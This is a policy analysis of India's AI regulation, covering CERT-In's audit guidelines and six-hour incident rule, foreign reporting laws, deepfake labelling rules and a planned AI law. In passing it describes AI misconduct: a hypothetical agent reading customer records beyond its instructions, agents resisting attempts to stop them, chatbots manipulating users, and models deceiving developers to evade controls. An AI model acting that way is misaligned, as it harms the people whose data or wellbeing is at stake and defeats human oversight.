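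### The audit guidelines of 4 November

Six weeks after the briefing, CERT-In issued guidelines on auditing the security of AI systems. They are the most likely result of the work that the sources said was under way, although nobody has confirmed this. According to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026), government bodies and private organisations must report all AI-related security incidents within six hours. They must also classify every AI system as low, moderate, high or critical risk, based on factors such as how much the system decides by itself, how sensitive its data are and whether anyone can undo the damage.

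The risk tier appears to determine how deep, frequent and independent the audits should be, but every organisation is supposed to cover the same nine domains, including governance, data quality and privacy, model risk, bias and explainability. So an audit could find unfairness that nobody has to report to CERT-In.

Organisations must keep audit logs for 180 days and synchronise the clocks of all their AI components. The 2022 Directions already required both of computer systems in general. A newer requirement is that an outsider must be able to trace and verify the training data, configurations, prompts and system changes. Those records would include a straying agent's instructions. But 180 days may be too short. If a developer told the company in Nagpur about an intrusion 200 days later, the company might already have deleted the evidence.

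All this could be expensive, particularly for small firms. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) reports that CERT-In does not relax its requirements for small firms' high-risk or critical systems. Auditors may also be scarce. CERT-In has approved 231 organisations for cybersecurity audits, according to the Press Information Bureau. If each completed one AI audit a week, they would manage about 12,000 a year, but far more organisations in India use AI.

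None of this is clearly compulsory. Hindustan Times points out that CERT-In did not say which legal provision it was using, when the guidelines apply or what happens to an organisation that ignores them. The provision matters because section 70B treats guidelines and directions differently. Subsection (4) includes issuing guidelines among CERT-In's general functions, whereas the criminal penalty applies to people who disobey a direction or withhold information under subsection (6).

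A company that hides an incident on the 2022 list therefore still risks prosecution. CERT-In would have a weak case against a company that fails to report an AI-related security incident not on the list, or that never holds an audit. The list already covers most such incidents, although "all AI-related security incidents" sounds broader.

A court might still use the guidelines to judge whether a company had been careless, and a government department could write them into its contracts. Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) cites an official who said the ministry was also considering a rule that would require online intermediaries to follow its advisories and guidelines or risk legal action. That would make the line between advice and law much less clear, at least for intermediaries. The rule might not extend to CERT-In's publications, and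 it would not bind a hospital or a car maker.

CERT-In continued to issue warnings after the audit guidelines. On 20 November, in an advisory rated "critical" on its *Advisories* page, it said its own searches had found attackers using groups of AI agents against companies, government bodies and research institutions. It advised organisations to account for automated intrusions in their monitoring and in their incident response plans.

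So "We are already doing that" was partly true. CERT-In later issued stricter guidance on content, mainly on the records organisations should keep. Its audit guidelines also state the norms more broadly than the 2022 list does. But CERT-In kept the six-hour timeframe and has not visibly made any of the new guidance a binding direction.

### The proposed AI incident database

The ministry's India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 also recommend a national database of AI incidents, which would cover many kinds of harm, not only breaches of computer security. The guidelines have no legal force and can only propose such databases, though Chambers says the framework "establishes" them.

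The idea is older than the guidelines. In June 2025, *Incident reporting is coming soon to an AI platform near you* (Grover, 2025) described a draft standard under which companies, developers and public institutions would report system failures, unexpected results and harmful effects of automated decisions. Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* adds that the plan concerned sectors such as telecommunications, power and energy. Without a common standard, a power company and a hospital would describe similar failures in different terms, and nobody could count them together.

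CeRAI prefers a federated database, in which each sector keeps its own records in a shared format and the ombudsman supervises the whole system. A medical regulator would probably judge a wrong dose better than a central office could. But a fault in a widely used model might appear once in medicine, once in banking and once in farming, and someone would have to compare records from all three sectors to see the pattern.

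A database would serve a different purpose from CERT-In's six-hour rule. People who study AI failures can wait weeks for a report, but they need honest accounts of causes and near misses. Organisations are more likely to supply these if they don't fear punishment. In the United States, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots since 1976, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

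The national database still appears to be only a proposal. CERT-In issued its June guidelines for vendors seven months after the ministry recommended the database. The guidelines don't mention the database and direct all reports to CERT-In.

### What other governments require

Six hours is already very short by international standards, and India's list covers much less serious events than most laws on AI incidents do.

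The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice from July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives this phrase definite deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The clock starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved. The first report must describe the harm and the chain of events and name the model, and an analysis of the root cause comes later. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break the underlying duties. (Another part of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants. In 2026 European lawmakers agreed to delay its main rules to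 December 2027 or later.)

California's SB 53, which defines a frontier model by its training computation, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers loss of control over a model or theft of its parameters if someone is injured or killed, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

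A developer gives the date, explains why the incident qualifies, describes it briefly and says whether it arose from the company's internal use of the model. India could easily ask developers about internal use too.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less time than in California, but the kinds of incident they must report are similar.

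China has no separate reporting law for frontier models, but its national rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. An operator of critical infrastructure has one hour to report a "relatively major" incident, and most other network operators have four. An incident is "relatively major" if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses above five million yuan (about $700,000). The rules cover software faults and human error as well as attacks. An operator that took reasonable precautions and reported properly may receive a lighter penalty or none. Since 1 January 2026, China's Cybersecurity Law has also had higher fines and a new article on AI.

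The invented case shows how differently these rules work. The developer discovers at 10:00 on day 20 that its agent has read a transport company's customer records, and tells the company at 10:00 on day 25. Suppose the company is in each place in turn, the developer does business there, and nobody is hurt.

| Rules | Who reports | To whom | Latest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2022 Directions | The developer, probably | CERT-In | Day 20, 16:00 |
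| India, 2022 Directions | The company | CERT-In | Day 25, 16:00 |
| EU, AI code of practice | The developer, if the breach is serious | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Day 25, 10:00 |
| EU, data protection law | The company, unless a risk to people is unlikely | The data protection authority | Day 28, 10:00 |
| California, SB 53 | Nobody | – | – |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Nobody | – | – |
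| China, incident rules | The company, if more than a million people's data leaked | The provincial cyberspace office | Day 25, 14:00 |

It is unclear whether the developer would have to report the incident in Europe. Reading one company's customer records may not be serious enough, and if the model is still unreleased, the developer could argue that the Act's duties do not yet apply to it. The California and New York AI laws do not apply because the agent has neither injured anyone nor deceived its developer, although the company may have to warn its customers under ordinary data breach laws. If the incident did qualify, the developer's report would be due on day 35 in California and day 23 in New York.

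China's four-hour limit is the only one in the table shorter than India's, and it applies to far fewer incidents. If the agent had read the records of 50,000 customers, the company would not have to report it under China's incident rules, but China's personal data law would still require the company to notify the authorities.

A Californian developer could therefore have to report an intrusion to India within six hours without ever having to report it to California. It could reasonably ask whether India meant the rule to cover it, and CERT-In's use of the word "voluntary" in October gives it an excuse not to report. A direction that named developers and gave them a realistic deadline, perhaps 24 hours to warn the victim and 72 to explain the cause, would be looser on paper than the present six-hour rule, but it would probably bring CERT-In more reports.

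## Regulation for user safety and the planned AI law

CERT-In's reporting rules protect computers and data, but do little for a pensioner deceived by a forged video or a teenager whose state of mind worsens after months of talking to a chatbot. When Vaishnaw talks about AI safety, he usually means protecting people from harms like these. In October 2026 he said that India needed a law and promised a consultation paper within a month. As of 6 December, the ministry had not published it.

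### What the minister means by user safety

Vaishnaw explains user safety by example. On 8 October, at the Indian launch of the World Bank's *World Development Report*, he said that the most important subject of the government's consultation paper on AI regulation would be "safety related to AI use", according to Rediff's *Government To Release AI Regulation Consultation Paper Within A Month* (2026). The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) lists deepfakes, cyberattacks and psychological disorders among the harms he named. He also wanted the paper to cover training for workers and to leave no section of society behind. Those are reasonable aims, but they aren't safety in the usual sense. The reports call his approach "human-first", a phrase that would be hard to turn into a rule.

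Fraud belongs on the list too, because criminals use false identities to get money. In a "digital arrest" scam, someone posing as a police officer on a video call frightens the victim into paying. Nadkarni (2026) reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that the ministry raised these scams with WhatsApp in the summer.

The safety of frontier models is a different subject from user safety. The main fears are that people lose control of a very capable system, or that someone uses one to kill on a large scale, perhaps with a biological weapon. The victims may never have used an AI product, and no one could repair the harm by deleting a video or paying compensation. Someone can make a deepfake with a cheap model that may be years behind the best, so a country with no frontier laboratory can still have a serious problem with user safety.

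Some concerns fall under both headings:

- Cyberattacks. The same skill can empty one customer's bank account or shut down a power grid. Nadkarni cites an IBM report that classed 26 per cent of malicious breaches in India as AI-generated.
- Agents that exceed their instructions. If an agent reads a patient's file without permission, the patient has lost some privacy. If thousands of more capable agents do similar things and resist attempts to stop them, people have lost control.
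- Manipulation. A chatbot that keeps a lonely user talking, to that user's harm, is pursuing something its makers probably did not intend. Researchers worry about the same fault in far more powerful systems.

Vaishnaw came closer to addressing frontier AI on 23 October, at a conference run by the broadcaster NDTV. He said AI must always remain under human control, according to Andhra Jyothy's *ఏఐ నియంత్రణకు చట్టం?* (2026), a Telugu news report. He also urged countries whose AI ecosystems rank among the world's top three or four to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). Countries don't need such an agreement to deal with forged videos.

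### Permission, then principles

India tried once to control AI models before their release, and gave up within about two weeks. An advisory in March 2024 told platforms to get permission before offering under-tested models, but it set no test for a model to pass and no deadline for officials to answer. Aravind Srinivas, who heads the American AI company Perplexity, called it a bad move. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister, said the ministry meant it for large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement but kept the advice to warn users about unreliable answers.

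Unlike Amodei's June 2026 proposal to limit deployment, the advisory had no computing-power threshold, so it could have applied to a farm chatbot.

The government then turned to voluntary principles. Vaishnaw has said its general approach is to balance innovation and regulation, but that where the two conflict "we consciously tilt towards innovation", according to Outlook Business' *India Bets on Innovation Over Regulation in AI*. In September 2025 he promised a governance framework, "hopefully before September 28". He already expected the government to turn the parts needed for citizens' safety into law over time, as The Week's *India's AI safety push* (2025) reports.

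The ministry published the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025, 38 days later than he had hoped. They set out seven principles and make recommendations in six areas of governance. According to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), they identify deepfakes, misinformation and algorithmic bias among the main risks. They recommend reviewing existing laws for gaps, including on liability and copyright, and setting up an AI governance group, an expert committee and an AI safety institute.

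On 19 December 2025 the government told the Rajya Sabha that existing laws and the regulators of individual industries could handle most AI regulation. EconoTimes paraphrased it as saying that India did not need a single law covering every sector "at that stage". After Vaishnaw's remark in September, this reads more like a decision to wait than a rejection of AI laws in principle.

### Which rules on AI content are in force

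While the government was saying that it needed no general AI law, it was preparing binding rules on AI-generated content as amendments to the Information Technology Rules of 2021, which apply to online platforms. The ministry notified the amendments on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later (Khaitan & Co, *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026*, 2026).

Further amendments are drafts. The ministry published one set on 30 March and added to it on 21 April.

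| Duty on platforms | Status |
|---|---|
| Remove unlawful material within 3 hours of a valid government or court order (previously 36) | In force since 20 February 2026 |
| Resolve complaints within 36 hours (previously 72), or 2 hours for matters such as nudity and impersonation (previously 24) | In force since 20 February 2026 |
| Label AI-generated content prominently and attach traceable metadata | In force since 20 February 2026 |
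| Keep the label visible for the whole length of a video | Draft of 21 April 2026 |
| Follow the ministry's written advisories and guidelines | Draft of 30 March 2026 |
| Accept government oversight of news that ordinary users post | Draft of 30 March 2026 |

News reports have confused the two sets. On 6 August, The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026) described the three-hour limit and the labels as proposals open for public comment. But the official statement that day, as reported by PTI in ThePrint's *Govt slashes online content takedown time to 2 hours for sensitive matters* (2026), dates the amendments to 10 February. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published in the gazette and dated 26 February, confirms that the amendments had already been issued, because it corrects misprints in their notification. The three-hour limit also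 covers unlawful material in general, not only material made with AI.

IndiaLaw's *Tightening the Safe Harbour* (2026) discusses the second set of amendments as if the ministry had enacted them, while Mondaq (2026) calls them a draft. Nothing published by 6 December shows that the ministry has finalised them.

The labelling rule is in force, but the government said it would give platforms time to build in labelling technology before enforcing it strictly, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Grants Social Media Platforms Time to Integrate AI-Labelling Tech* (2026). It had already softened the rule. The October 2025 draft required labels to cover at least 10 per cent of an image, or the first 10 per cent of a sound recording, and the law firm Freshfields notes that the final version requires only clear and prominent labelling. The April proposal would restore some of that strictness by requiring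 the label to stay on screen throughout.

The draft on advisories could change much more. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act gives platforms "safe harbour" from liability for what their users post, as long as they take the care that the rules require. Under the draft, that care would include obeying the ministry's written instructions. The ministry would have to state the legal basis of each instruction and keep it consistent with the Act. Critics object that platforms could become liable for ignoring orders that neither Parliament nor a court had examined, according to ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026). If such a rule had existed in March 2024, and the ministry had found a legal basis for its permission requirement, a platform that ignored the advisory would have risked losing its safe harbour.

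### A forged video and the "techno-legal" approach

Vaishnaw says AI needs a "techno-legal solution" because no government can regulate it by law alone. He made the same point about deepfakes a year earlier, in NDTV's *India will have deepfake regulations very soon* (2025). This approach combines a legal duty with a technical tool that helps people carry out the duty or prove a breach. Patel (2026) adds in *India adopts 'techno-legal' approach to regulate AI, minister says* that the tools should be Indian and the results good enough to use in court.

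Suppose a criminal uses an AI service to make a video in which a well-known banker recommends a bogus investment. The February rules and the government's tools would work roughly like this:

1. The service puts a visible label on the video and hidden metadata in the file, so that others can trace where it came from.
2. The criminal removes both and uploads the video to a social network. The network has to check with automated tools whether the video is synthetic, and act on the result.
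3. If the network misses it, the banker complains of impersonation, and the network has two hours to deal with the complaint. An authorised agency can also send a removal notice through SAHYOG, a government portal, and the network then has three hours.
4. If the network knowingly leaves the video up, it risks losing its safe harbour, and people who lost money could try to hold it liable.

Step 2 depends most on technology. The government is paying for detectors, including Saakshya, which the Indian Institutes of Technology in Jodhpur and Madras developed, according to *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (IANS, 2026). Detectors are necessary because metadata is easy to lose. For example, filming a screen with a phone creates a new file without the original's metadata.

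Even a good detector makes many mistakes when most videos are genuine. Suppose, with invented figures, that people upload a million videos a day and 1 per cent are deepfakes. The detector catches 95 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. Then

correct alarms = 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500, and false alarms = 990,000 × 0.02 = 19,800.

Two-thirds of the flagged videos would be genuine, and 500 fakes would still get through. These errors do limited damage if a network only labels flagged videos, but a network that deletes them silences thousands of people a day. Human reviewers could correct the mistakes if they had time. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in New Delhi, objected to the February rules for this reason, saying the short deadlines leave little room for human review and push platforms to remove too much.

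The technical half of the approach still leaves the government with legal choices. Even with a detector, someone has to decide how many genuine videos a platform may wrongly remove to catch one more fake.

### What industry would be responsible for

Vaishnaw said on 8 October that "the industry has to take the primary responsibility" for cybersecurity, safety, harm to users, psychological disorders and deepfakes. That could mean companies pay when something goes wrong, or that they write and enforce their own standards, which might protect users less than an ordinary law would. Aryan reports that Vaishnaw wanted industry to have a significant role in implementing the regulations, which fits either reading.

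He did not say which companies he meant. One company may train a model, another may build a chatbot on it, and a third may put that chatbot in its shopping app. If the chatbot encourages a depressed user to stop taking medicine, each company can blame the others.

India's existing law does not settle whether AI chatbots count as intermediaries. The safe harbour protects intermediaries, which handle other people's content, but a chatbot composes its own answers. Manish Tewari, an opposition member of Parliament, asked the government in the summer whether chatbots qualify. Nadkarni reports that Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, replied that it depends on the service, what the AI system does and which provisions apply. That may be correct, but it is too vague for companies to plan around. A chatbot operator that is not an intermediary would lose the safe harbour and might also escape the duties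 that go with it, such as the two-hour deadline for complaints.

Tewari has also put forward a bill on children's online safety that would require platforms to anticipate risks when they design a service. A similar duty for chatbots would address psychological harm much better than removing content, because the damage builds up over months of conversation and there is often no single message to remove. Nadkarni does not expect Parliament to take up Tewari's bill or two other child safety bills from individual members.

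### From a conversation to a late consultation paper

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Vaishnaw called for a new legal framework for cybersecurity, according to Deccan Herald's *Govt mulling to create new legal framework to handle cyber security challenges* (2026). In June he extended the call to AI, saying that the technology had outgrown the Information Technology Act. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that this seemed to contradict the government's earlier position. Its *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) suggested that the new provisions might instead go into a long-planned revision of the Act.

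Signs that India would make a new AI law became firmer in July. *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) reports that S. Krishnan of the ministry said on 3 July, "We may need to make a new law." He gave no timetable and called it "a conversation which has commenced". On 9 July he said that the government would begin discussions with interested groups and start drafting.

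By 19 July Krishnan was asking for "a well-calibrated set of rules" that would not stifle innovation. He said the United States, once the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now restricting access to certain frontier models. Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) lists the risks of frontier models among the things the Indian framework would address. This does not fit well with the September briefing, in which the ministry's sources treated those models as an issue for other countries.

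On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a paper within a month. He said "I'll request the department to come out with" one, which suggests that the ministry still did not have a finished draft three months after Krishnan announced the start of drafting. The deadline was therefore ambitious from the start.

Vaishnaw went further on 23 October, saying that the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" at which India should come up with a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). The consultation paper was now due in the "coming weeks", but no date was given. EconoTimes noted that he did not explain what had changed the government's mind. CERT-In's warning on 15 October about AI agents on Indian systems may have led him to use stronger language. It can't have been the original reason for the change, because he had already said on 8 October that the time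 had come for a regulatory framework.

The one-month deadline passed on 8 November. Four weeks later, Hindustan Times reported that the paper was late and that the ministry had cited developments in advanced AI models. The newspaper linked the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption. The day before the report, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

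The ministry's reason makes some sense. If officials had planned a paper mainly about deepfakes, they might well want to rewrite the part on cybersecurity after news like that. But a consultation paper is meant to ask questions, so the ministry could have published this one with a question about encryption. Advanced models will also keep developing, so the same reason would justify further delays.

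An AI law would take years to have an effect, so a late paper matters less than it may seem. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, and companies' duty to report breaches under it begins in May 2027, three years and nine months later. If Parliament passed an AI law in the middle of 2027 and the government took equally long to put it into effect, the main duties would begin in the spring of 2031. The amendments on AI-generated content took less than four months from draft to notification. This difference in speed gives the ministry a strong practical reason to keep using rules under the old Act, whatever it thinks of a new one.

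### The case for a law and the case against

Shivangi Nadkarni, an executive at the Indian software company Persistent Systems, thinks a central law might bring structure and clarity to a growing number of principles, government bodies, sector rules and court decisions. For example, a bank that offers a chatbot now has to consider the central bank's directions, CERT-In's audit guidelines, the content rules and the data protection act, and still doesn't know whether the chatbot has safe harbour.

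Victims have an even stronger interest. On 5 August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes that falsely linked Nitin Gadkari, a government minister, and his family to wrongdoing over an ethanol programme. The existing law worked for him, but the judges asked why platforms had no effective way of dealing with plainly abusive material unless the victim went to court. Most people can't afford to go to court, and even fewer could do so within the few hours it takes a forged video to spread.

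Accountability is another argument for an AI Act. IndiaLaw, a law firm, says the draft on advisories centralises authority in the government and shrinks the safe harbour. Members of Parliament don't debate advisories, but they would at least debate an Act before it bound anyone. People who distrust the ministry's power over platforms therefore have a reason to want an Act, provided it limits that power. If it let the ministry fill in all the details later, they would be worse off than under the present law, because the same instructions would have firmer legal backing.

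The first argument against an AI law is the government's own statement of December 2025. Fraud is illegal whether or not the criminal uses AI, and a medical regulator knows more about medical software than a general AI regulator would. Judges can also apply old statutes to new technology, as the Delhi High Court did in July when it refused the news agency ANI an interim order against OpenAI. The court found at that early stage that an exception in the Copyright Act covered the storage of ANI's articles for training.

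Krishnan himself pointed to another objection when he said that "the law has to keep pace with technology" and that designing such a framework is a challenge. A definition written around chatbots in 2026 might not suit what people use in 2031. Start-ups also worry, as they did in March 2024, that a small firm of ten people may drop a product if it needs permission, while a large company can hire lawyers to handle the requirement.

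These objections count against a broad law, especially one that required permission for everything. They are much weaker against a short Act that settled who is liable when a chatbot harms someone and what a developer must do before offering one to children. Courts could eventually settle liability case by case, but only after enough people had suffered harm and sued.

### Whether a new law fits with refusing to slow down

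The ministry's sources rejected a pause in research. A government can consistently reject a pause and still want a user safety law, because such a law mainly governs products that people already use.

A law is harder to reconcile with PTI's broader summary, that India sees no reason to slow its AI efforts. Any duty to test a product, label it or assess its effect on children takes time, and it falls on applications, which India says it puts first. Paperwork that would barely slow a frontier laboratory with thousands of staff could delay a farm-advice application for months. User-safety rules could therefore slow India's chosen kind of AI more than a halt to frontier training would. The delay may well be worth it, but the government would have to defend it as a slowdown in return for safety, which is what the September calls proposed for frontier AI.

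It is also unclear which risks Vaishnaw thinks have crossed the "threshold". If he meant deepfakes and fraud, his position is consistent with the sources'. If he also meant models that escape human control, India would be legislating about a danger that comes from foreign laboratories. A national law could restrict which models companies offer in India, but it couldn't make those laboratories train more slowly. For that, India would have to take part in the international agreements it has mostly stayed out of.

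His appeal to the leading three or four AI countries suggests that India would take part, since he probably counts it among them. In January he rejected the International Monetary Fund's description of India as a "second-tier" AI economy, Patel reports, and cited a Stanford University ranking that put India third on measures such as talent and investment as well as models. India can thus be described as a leader when the minister asks for common standards, and as "not at the frontier end of it" when a journalist asks about a pause. Both descriptions are defensible because they are based on different measures, but other governments will want to know which one India means when they ask it to accept limits.

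A law requiring tests before release would be a clearer answer, because it would bind Indian developers as well as foreign ones. Any such law will come too late for the most ambitious Indian model announced so far, a trillion-parameter model that Sarvam AI promised by the end of January 2027. On 6 December the government had not yet published its first questions about what an AI law should contain.
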